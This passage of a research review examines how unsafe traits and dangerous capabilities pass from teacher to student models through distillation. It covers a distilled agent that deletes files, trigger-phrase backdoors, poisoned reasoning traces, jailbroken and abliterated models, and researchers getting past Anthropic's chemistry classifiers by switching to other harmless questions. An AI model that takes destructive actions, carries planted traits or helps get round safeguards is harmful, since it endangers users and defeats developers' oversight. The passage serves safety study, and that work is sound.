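Konig and colleagues calculate a transfer ratio by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. At the greatest strength, Qwen's ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, and Llama's is 0.32. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, so a mildly damaged teacher may do little harm to some students.

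Scores in the controls rose by only one or two points, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning as the cause. But the experiment didn't include a teacher steered in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has this effect. The student may also have imitated something visible, such as a more compliant tone.

### An agent that deletes files

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) is the most detailed test of a dangerous habit. It studies agents, which are models that act through software tools. Dang, Xie and Younis fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account, until it chose deletion more than 80% of the time.

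This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing a directory or generating a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama, the student, on the rest and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive, back up or flag for review. For each task, they recorded the student's first action, ignoring steps that only gathered information.

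The student chose a destructive action in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose control teacher had trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action 16.4% of the time. Another control teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time.

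Dang and colleagues trace this to the form of the plans. The deleting teacher's plans averaged about ten words and one tool call, whereas the original model's plans had about 65 words and three or four calls. The control teachers' plans were similarly short. A student that learns to commit immediately to a single action will sometimes choose a destructive one.

The researchers therefore built a second test in which the tools worked and the agent had up to eight turns, so it could investigate a problem before acting.

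| Model | First action destructive, % | Episodes ending in destruction, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 8B | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9 | 33.9 |

This is the study's best evidence, because the controls stayed close to the original model on first actions while the student of the deleting teacher did not. When the instructions forbade destruction, that student complied in nearly every condition, so it had not become reckless in general, although its rate of destructive actions reached 14.1% in one condition.

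The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that ended very far apart, and the other combinations of teacher and student varied nearly as much:

| Teacher | Student | Original student model, % | Three training runs, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 | 16.6 |
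| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 22.6, 5.2, 20.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 16.0, 2.2, 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 | 25.5 |

Transfer from Llama to Qwen looks weak. Destructive behavior rose by 9.3 points, compared with 34.3 between two copies of Llama 8B. One of the three Qwen students also ended up far less destructive than the original Qwen, so these runs can't establish that the behavior transfers between model families. Larger Qwen models did acquire it from Qwen teachers. The average rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion, and every run was above its baseline.

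Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase was present. The teacher learned this rule but did not pass it on to its students, whose behaviour changed by at most one percentage point when the phrase was present. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the teacher was destructive in just half its training examples and may have learned the habit less strongly.

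Dang and colleagues also scaled back their earlier results. Their first evaluation used 20 tasks and found an apparent difference between teaching a larger model and a smaller one. With 100 tasks, the effects shrank and the difference disappeared. They also withdrew a claim that having more actions to choose from weakens the transferred habit, because the original model's destructive choices fell just as steeply.

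Their experiment with shell commands still uses the older method. The habit it tested was using `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions, as a first step. The Qwen student did this in 45% of tasks, up from 0% before training. This suggests more transfer between families than the deletion experiment does, but the test had only 20 tasks. In a more realistic test on TerminalBench, the student set the most permissive file access first in two of 26 tasks, which could be chance.

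### Why shared weights pull a student towards its teacher

Most of the strong results come from a teacher and student that started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, which Kitkana and Arora (2026) restate in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The explanation is easiest to follow with a squared loss.

Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that learning the habit moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$, to $\theta_T$. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for a model's outputs on input $x$, and $J(x)$ for the matrix of how fast each output changes with each weight at $\theta_0$. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs:

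$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(\theta,x)-f(\theta_T,x)\rVert^2$$

For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. The student's first step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, is therefore

$$\Delta_S=-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

Taking the inner product with the teacher's change gives

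$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never steps against the teacher's change. It steps partly in the same direction, whatever the training inputs are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. Each input contributes zero or more to that movement, so a developer who removes some of them can reduce it but can't reverse it.

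If the teacher learned the habit by taking a gradient step on some loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{habit}}$, $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. A student step that has a positive inner product with $\Delta_T$ also reduces the loss, so the student starts to learn the habit.

As an example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $ax_1+bx_2$ for an input $(x_1,x_2)$. The teacher and student both start at $(1,1)$, and training takes the teacher to $(3,2)$, a change of $(2,1)$. The student then trains on the teacher's output for a single input, $(1,-1)$. The teacher outputs $3-2=1$ and the student outputs $1-1=0$, so the gradient of half the squared error is $(0-1)\times(1,-1)=(-1,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student moves by $(0.5,-0.5)$. The inner product of this move with the teacher's change is $2\times0.5+1\times(-0.5)=0.5$, which is positive.

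The student's first weight has moved towards the teacher's value, but its second has moved away. The guarantee applies to the teacher's change as a whole, so a behaviour that depended only on the second weight would move away from the teacher's.

If the student starts at $(2,-2)$ instead, its output is 4 and the teacher's is still 1, so it moves by $-0.5\times3\times(1,-1)=(-1.5,1.5)$. The inner product with the teacher's change is $-3+1.5=-1.5$, which is negative, so training on the same input from the same teacher now moves the student against the teacher's change. In real networks with different starting weights, a weight in one may also have a completely different function from the corresponding weight in the other.

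The derivation also covers only a teacher with altered weights, but in many experiments the teacher has the original weights and a special instruction. It assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs, but a filter that rejects responses for their content changes what the student matches. Finally, it describes only the first training step. As training continues, the student's weights move away from $\theta_0$ and the guarantee no longer holds.

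Kitkana and Arora tested longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless extra ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student, starting from the same weights, learned only to copy the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards digit recognition on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before.

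So the pull can last through many steps, and it caused the transfer in this network. Language models are much larger and learn from sampled words, so the digit experiment supports the theory but doesn't show how much the theory explains in language models.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They varied the rank of the added weights, which sets their capacity. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks, and the best rank differed between animals. When they trained all the weights, the transfer disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer when all the weights are trained, in three other experiments with Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. It reports no transfer with plain gradient descent either, which, unlike adaptive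 optimisers such as Adam, does not adjust the step size for each weight.

Nief and colleagues also found that the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, had to match between training and testing. One student was trained under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time under the default prompt but only 12.9% under an empty one.

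However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found counterexamples. The small model Pythia-160M picked up preferences when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent, although this needed a much higher learning rate. Kitkana and Arora's digit network didn't use LoRA either. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA's settings seem to determine whether it appears in many chat models of ordinary size.

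Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student have to share. They trained students on numbers under many settings and counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control, % | Median gain in those runs, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
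| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14 | 2.5 |

Here "initial weights" means the random numbers a model has before any training. Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually tiny. The derivation can explain only the first row, so transfer must also happen in some other way.

A failure to transfer may also be due to the student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In theory, this is the teacher's own prompt, because any other prompt adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the loss. On data from Qwen teachers, their method produced a prompt naming the animal in the teacher's prompt in 18 of 20 attempts.

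Students trained on data from Llama models barely changed under standard training, but they too picked up the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the student's embedding matrix, the part that turns each token into numbers. An unaffected student is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is clean, since a different training method might bring out the trait.

### What carries the habit

One idea is token entanglement, proposed by Amir Zur and colleagues, in which unrelated tokens become associated inside a model. Because a network represents a large vocabulary in a limited space, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of certain numbers. A student that learns to write those numbers more often would then come to favour owls.

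Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone could transfer a teacher's bias. They measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed the original order but preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models. In OLMo models it preserved only 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments on chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect. Frequencies evidently carry part of the signal, but how much depends on the model.

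Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, looked at how the signal builds up. They scored each response $r$ to a prompt $p$ by how much more likely the model is to write it under the biased instruction than under $K$ neutral ones:

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid s_{\text{biased}},p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,p)$$

Some responses score below zero, but the average over the biased teacher's own responses can't be negative, because it equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. Liu and colleagues propose that each response shifts the student slightly along an internal direction for the trait, and that these shifts add up.

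For single training steps, a response's score correlated only weakly with the student's movement (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group removes noise, which would raise the correlation anyway, so better evidence comes from an experiment in which they penalized the student for drifting too far along the trait direction. The penalty cut the rate of malicious responses in Qwen from 29.55% to 6.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task.

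The same study found much weaker transfer between model families. A Qwen student gave malicious responses 45.2% of the time after training on high-scoring numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, but less than 1% of the time after training on numbers from Llama or Gemma teachers. In tests with a love of owls as the trait, some students with a teacher from another family moved towards it early in training and then moved back.

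Token entanglement and drift are compatible explanations, because token entanglement concerns what in the data carries the trait, while drift concerns how the student absorbs it. Neither has been shown to explain why the agent deletes files.

For that agent, Dang and colleagues consider the odder possibility that the filter itself carries the signal. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the teacher's plans in the three main runs. If a teacher mentions deletion more on some tasks than on others, filtering leaves a biased sample of tasks that reflects the teacher's deletion habit. The remaining plans could therefore be harmful as a set even if each one is harmless.

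Across ten conditions, students tended to become more destructive when the filter removed more data, but the pattern could be chance. It would also arise if the most destructive teachers triggered the filter most often and had the strongest habit to pass on. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models inherited the habit even though the filter kept most of their data, so students can inherit it without heavy filtering.

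Two other explanations for the agent's behavior also fail. The clipped style can't explain the habit, since the control teachers wrote the same way. Direct imitation of the visible actions can't explain it either, because the deleting teacher's plans that survived filtering used less consequential tools than the control's, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues conclude that they can't identify what in the data transmitted the habit, and suggest that the student's weights may simply have moved closer to the teacher's, as the derivation predicts.

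### On-policy training does not prevent transfer

Askin and colleagues showed that on-policy training doesn't close the hidden channel, even though the student is never given any of the teacher's text.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it to teach the original model in three ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student copied the teacher's text. In off-policy distillation, it also matched the teacher's probability for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen. The prompts were either maths problems or harmless questions on a wide range of topics. The table shows how often each student then gave coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful answers to medical and sports questions.

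| Training | Harmless general prompts, % | Maths problems, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' averaged 83.3%. Even training on maths problems, the usual material for trace distillation, roughly quadrupled the original rate.

On-policy training might only have reinforced the occasional bad answers that the student wrote by itself. To test this, the researchers had another model remove misaligned responses before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the text. The student became just as misaligned as without the filter.

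Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the teacher from that of the text's source. Qwen3-14B students trained with a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to between 61.5% and 65.2% of medical tutoring questions. The result was similar whether the text came from that teacher or from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the students' rate on the same questions was 5.0% to 8.5%. The teacher's probabilities determined the domain in which the misalignment appeared, and the text affected how much of it the students learned.

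This channel requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it matters most to developers who distil their own models or open ones. The same three methods also returned misaligned students almost to their original behaviour when the teacher was aligned. OPSA uses a frozen copy of the student as its teacher, so it relies on that copy being safe.

### What the trace adds

Most of these experiments used numbers or short text, so they show what a teacher can pass to a student through data in general. Reasoning traces also give reasons for the teacher's behaviour, which can change what a student learns from the same behaviour.

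Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, a study of emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Developers can reduce it with an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training that makes the bad behaviour look reasonable, but the model may misbehave when it later sees a similar prompt.

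The researchers used a system prompt to tell Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions incorrectly on purpose, as if playing a game. Qwen reasoned about each question and then gave a confident false answer. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 of these responses, with or without the reasoning traces, and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which Qwen had not reasoned. They then asked DeepSeek-V3.1 open questions unrelated to trivia, such as how to make a quick buck, with the training prompt still in place.

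| Training data | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4 |
| Answers written after reasoning, traces removed | 6.3 |
| Answers with full traces | 3.1 |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces work as a longer inoculation prompt. A trace might include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which would make the student less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that lies.

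But most of the fall happened without any trace text. Having Qwen reason before answering was enough to lower misalignment from 18.4% to 6.3%, perhaps because its answers changed or because the data kept the empty markers where the traces had been. The traces themselves account for the last 3.2 points. The effect was weaker when Qwen3-32B was the student. All three figures apply only under the exact training prompt. Under similar or opposite prompts, both versions of the reasoning data left misalignment close to the original model's level. The researchers also switched off DeepSeek's reasoning for the test, so the result doesn't show how the student behaves when it writes its own trace.

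The teacher in this case also had an innocent reason for its bad answers, and its traces included that reason explicitly. Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teachers had no such reason, and their traces passed on the misalignment even after filtering. A trace probably helps when it gives an innocent reason for the behaviour, but there are no grounds to expect the same help when the teacher's reasons are bad or missing from the trace.

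An attacker can also poison public datasets of reasoning traces, as *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes. The attacker adds a pattern to a trace but leaves the question, the core of the reasoning and the correct final answer intact. Students trained on the altered data carry the pattern into other tasks, including ones in unrelated fields. Earlier attacks of this kind usually relied on wrong answers, which a developer can catch. The poisoned traces would pass DeepSeek's main filter for R1's traces, which checked whether the answer was correct.

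### What filters miss

Dang and colleagues tried a stronger filter than a word list by having another model read every surviving plan and flag any hint of destruction. This model caught all five test cases that the word filter would have missed, but it found only one more plan to remove from the real data. The students' average rate of destructive actions did not fall. It was 35.5% before the stronger filter and 41.8% after.

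A developer could instead estimate how much each token in the data contributes to the student learning the trait, and delete the tokens that contribute most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that most methods for doing this correctly identify the most influential tokens. But training on the tokens the methods rate least influential sometimes transfers as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

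Filters that remove most of the bad examples can make misalignment harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat data mixed with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. A developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would have thought it safe. This result and Nief and colleagues' result with system prompts both suggest that testers should include prompts that resemble the training data.

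Changing the training method may reduce transfer more than filtering the data does, though the evidence conflicts. Liminal training penalises the student for moving away from its original behaviour at first, then gradually relaxes the penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers and reasoning traces. It substantially reduced transfer and worked more consistently than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it mostly delayed the transfer, and the student's accuracy on digits fell only from 55% to 49%. Liu and colleagues' penalty is more precise, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

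Testing the teacher doesn't fully predict what the student will inherit. Tang and colleagues taught Pythia teachers to prefer bears by training them on documents that stated the preference. When the statement came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, where the habit can appear.

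The risk also depends on how closely the teacher and student are related. R1's traces were used to train Qwen and Llama models, which do not share R1's weights, so hidden transfer was probably weak and the loss of refusals described earlier was the larger danger. When a developer trains a model on traces from a modified copy of that model, the traces suit the student's own style, which helps preserve its abilities, but any fault in the copy also passes most easily to the student.

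## Experiments on the transfer of dangerous capabilities

A student that never refuses harmful requests is dangerous only if its answers work. Most of the experiments so far measured what students are willing or tend to do. Two others measured whether a student gets better at dangerous tasks after learning from a teacher's harmless outputs. One is about chemical weapons and trains the student on ordinary answers, while the other is about hacking and uses reasoning traces.

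### Harmless chemistry answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone could use a closed model to improve an open one without ever asking the closed model for anything harmful. The closed model is good at chemistry but refuses to help with weapons. The open model is less capable in chemistry, but it will help with anything once someone has removed its refusals.

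The researchers first had a jailbroken copy of Claude rate how useful each candidate chemical would be for weapons, and dropped any that averaged more than 2 out of 5. They then collected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to questions about making 5,000 harmless chemicals. A better filter for harmful requests would not have blocked this data, which makes the result more worrying. They fine-tuned four open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers and tested them on eight tasks about producing or processing chemical weapons. Anthropic researchers had previously used these tasks to evaluate the company's safeguards.

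All four student models were "abliterated", meaning that other people had already altered them so that they never refuse. The experiment therefore measures only ability. It can't show whether the training would have weakened a student's refusals, or whether reasoning traces would have taught the students more than answers did. The effect on refusals hardly matters to someone with bad intentions, who can download a model that never refuses.

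### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that training closes:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is a score on some test, $W$ is the weak open model before training, $F$ is the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ is the strong frontier model with its safeguards bypassed. Suppose $W$ scores 2.0 on a task, $S$ scores 4.0, and $F$ scores 2.8. Fine-tuning has then gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0, or 40% of the gap. If $F$ scored 1.8, the result would be −10%, and if it scored 5.6, the result would be 180%.

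The percentage depends on which strong model sets the upper end. If a newer model scores 6.0 on the same task, the student that scored 2.8 has recovered only 20% of the gap to that model. Small gaps also distort the measure. If a student scores 3.8 before training and the strong model scores 4.0, a student that reaches 4.1 has recovered 150% of the gap by improving only 0.3 points. Kaunismaa and colleagues apply a noise threshold when they average across tasks, presumably to limit this problem.

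The percentage of the gap recovered also doesn't measure how good the strong model is. A student could recover 40% of the gap to a model whose own instructions would fail.

### How the answers were graded

Judging whether a long chemical procedure would work is difficult. The usual automatic method is a rubric that counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. It works badly because an answer can contain most of the terms and still put the steps in an impossible order.

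The researchers therefore developed what they call an anchored comparison. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with several reference answers from DeepSeek-R1 and jailbroken copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the task's three or four main subgoals, it compares technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together. The average difference gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

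The team checked both methods in three ways. Chemical weapons experts read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and chose the one more likely to work in each pair. The team also had GPT-4.1 insert realistic mistakes into good answers to see whether the scores would fall. Finally, the team graded published, independently verified procedures for harmless chemicals alongside answers from Claude and Llama to the same problems.

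| Check | Anchored comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' choices | 88% | 75% |
| Inserted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Published procedures | 4.6 out of 8 | about 40% of terms |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 out of 8 | 82% of terms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 out of 8 | about 40% of terms |

The anchored comparison is clearly the better method. Choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72% of the time, so the rubric was barely better than picking by length. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the answers to a similar length so that a student couldn't score higher just by writing more.

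Some of the pairs were probably easy to judge because they came from models of very different ability, which makes the 88% less impressive. The anchored comparison also missed about half of the inserted mistakes, and in this kind of chemistry a single mistake can ruin the procedure.

Based on the last three rows, a student that closed 40% of the gap between Llama and Claude on those harmless problems would score only about 1.5, compared with 4.6 for a procedure known to work.

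### What the students gained

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the weapons tasks. The smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. The older method, which used a rubric, gave a much higher figure for the 70B model, 61.5%.

Two baselines show that Claude's answers were responsible for most of the gain. In one, the open model trained on questions and answers it had written itself. In the other, it trained on 14 million tokens of free chemistry textbooks, compared with 9.7 million tokens from Claude. Both produced small gains or none. But the textbooks covered only high-school and undergraduate chemistry, so the second baseline doesn't show what a person could achieve with specialist literature.

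To test whether the students had learned only to imitate a better model's style, the researchers trained Llama on Claude's answers about other subjects, which were similar in length and format. Training on the most closely related branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, training on biology recovered 16.9%, and training on a more distant branch of chemistry recovered 7% to 11%. Style may explain some of the gain, but most of it depended on the subject.

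It is less clear what the students learned about that subject. For four of the tasks, the researchers checked how often Llama's answers contained a valid overall method. After training, this rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. When the prompt included the correct method, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as well as the original did. Harmless examples can therefore teach a model a dangerous method it did not produce before, but much of the improvement probably came from a better general grasp of chemistry.

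### Stronger teachers and more data

The effect grew with each new model that Anthropic and OpenAI released. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the answers, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap, and about 180% on one task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still set the upper end of the gap, so these figures measure how far the student came toward Sonnet, a frontier model less than a year older than Opus, rather than toward Opus itself.

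More data also helped. The student kept improving up to 10,000 examples on some tasks, but stopped improving at 500 on others. Anyone who can pay for more answers can therefore make the student somewhat better on some tasks.

The teacher's safeguards reduced the gain but didn't prevent it. When the researchers trained Llama on openly harmful questions and answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless data. They had removed every training example that mentioned a chemical in the test, so the difference isn't due to memorised answers. Harmless data from Claude 4 Opus did better than harmful data from the older model. This comparison is rough because the team collected the two datasets differently, but it suggests that a stronger teacher can more than make up for the information lost to its refusals.

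The team also got past a stricter safeguard, a demonstration system in which Anthropic had put classifiers around the model to block dangerous chemistry. The system refused 99.92% of the harmless questions from the original method, but the researchers collected 4,035 usable answers after switching to a different kind of harmless question. The student recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% using the original questions and an unguarded Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers might have to verify who their customers are before giving them access to advanced chemistry.

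Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to present distillation as dangerous. But they showed that Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the attack, which is an inconvenient result for the company.

### Full traces against summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports the hacking experiment, which was meant to test whether showing users summaries instead of full traces keeps dangerous skills from spreading.

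The teacher was in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It worked through programming and defensive security tasks, and OpenAI used records of this work to train two students from the same starting model. One student learned from the full traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that users see, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both students then went through light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

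The scores below come from *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in programs such as those browsers use. SEC-bench Pro is another test of security skills. The budget is the amount of text, in weighted tokens, that a student could write while working.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Summaries, % | Full traces, % |
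|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 (largest) | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 (largest) | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student with full traces performed better in every comparison at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that full traces of permitted work can teach skills beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits how far those skills spread.

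The summaries also taught the student something useful, or at least didn't prevent it from learning. Reinforcement learning raised the summary student's SEC-bench Pro score by 29.1 points, far more than the 7.8-point gap that remained between the two students. That gap had been 11.8 points before reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, however, the gap widened from 6.4 points to 9.8, so these results don't show whether further training would close it.

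At the small budget, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on full traces. A likely reason is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length and uses up the budget before it finishes, while one trained on summaries learns to reason briefly. The advantage of full traces may therefore depend on whether the user can run the student for a long time, which a serious attacker probably can.

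### Missing comparisons

Neither press report gives the starting model's score, so the performance gap recovered can't be calculated. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the starting model scored 10%, the student trained on full traces recovered about 29% of the gap to Astra, and the student trained on summaries recovered 18%. If the starting model scored 25%, those figures would be 15% and less than 2%, and providing only summaries would have prevented nearly all of the capability transfer.

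A copy trained with the same reinforcement learning but without any teacher's data would also be a useful comparison, because reinforcement learning alone might have produced much of the final score.

The two students also trained on different amounts of text, because a full trace is much longer than its summary. The same problem affected Ren and colleagues' comparison of long traces and short solutions. OpenAI could have separated the effect of length from that of content by giving the summary student more tasks, until both students had trained on the same number of tokens.

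The results also do not establish that the defensive security tasks taught the students to attack. The training included ordinary programming too, which could have improved their hacking by making them better programmers. Kaunismaa and colleagues addressed a similar doubt by training on several unrelated subjects, which would also work here. In any case, attack and defence overlap a great deal, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

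The experiment used only one kind of teacher and one starting model, and the press reports mention no repeated runs. Repeats matter in this field because results can vary widely between training runs, as they did in Dang and colleagues' work. OpenAI says it will test other students and training methods.

OpenAI also has an interest in this conclusion. The company already withheld its traces, and it sells access to the models that distillation would copy. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed the US government to act on distillation by Chinese companies. OpenAI published the small-budget result even though it weakens the company's case, so there is no sign that it showed only the favourable scores. But other researchers can't easily repeat the test while OpenAI withholds Astra's full traces.

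### An independent test in mathematics

The nearest independent test found a much smaller benefit from hiding traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on maths problems with either a teacher's full traces or approximate traces that another model had reconstructed from summaries. The students with full traces did better before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the two groups performed essentially the same on the two harder maths tests. Results were similar with traces from an open Qwen teacher and from two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

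Their explanation uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that succeed, so it needs at least one success. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of any success in a batch of 32. If training on a teacher's traces raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance becomes 81%. The student still fails most of the time, so a test at this stage would show little progress, but reinforcement learning can now make success common.

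The measurements fit this account. In most of the models tested, reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation alone did, while distillation did more to increase the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy. An approximate trace may therefore be nearly as useful as the original, as long as it leads the student to an occasional correct solution.

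OpenAI's student models also went through reinforcement learning, yet the gap between them remained, possibly because OpenAI apparently trained directly on the summaries, without first reconstructing longer traces from them. If so, the test may overstate how much summaries would hinder a competent attacker. The gap may also have remained because summaries lose more information when the task is long. A maths solution might have a handful of important steps, whereas an attempt to exploit a browser can involve hundreds of small observations about what failed.

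Javaheri and colleagues' evidence also has limits. No student that went through both kinds of training had more than 3 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. They mostly left an easier maths test out of the comparison between full and reconstructed traces, and on that test the reconstructed traces sometimes made the students forget more. They also didn't measure dangerous abilities or refusals. Their result gives reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it isn't a failed replication.

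Hacking also differs from chemistry in how well it suits reinforcement learning. A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works, so a student model can practise on its own. There is no comparable way for a computer to check a chemical procedure. An AI grader could replace laboratory tests, but the best one in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study missed about half of the inserted mistakes, so a student trained on its scores would learn some incorrect chemistry.

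### Biology and replication

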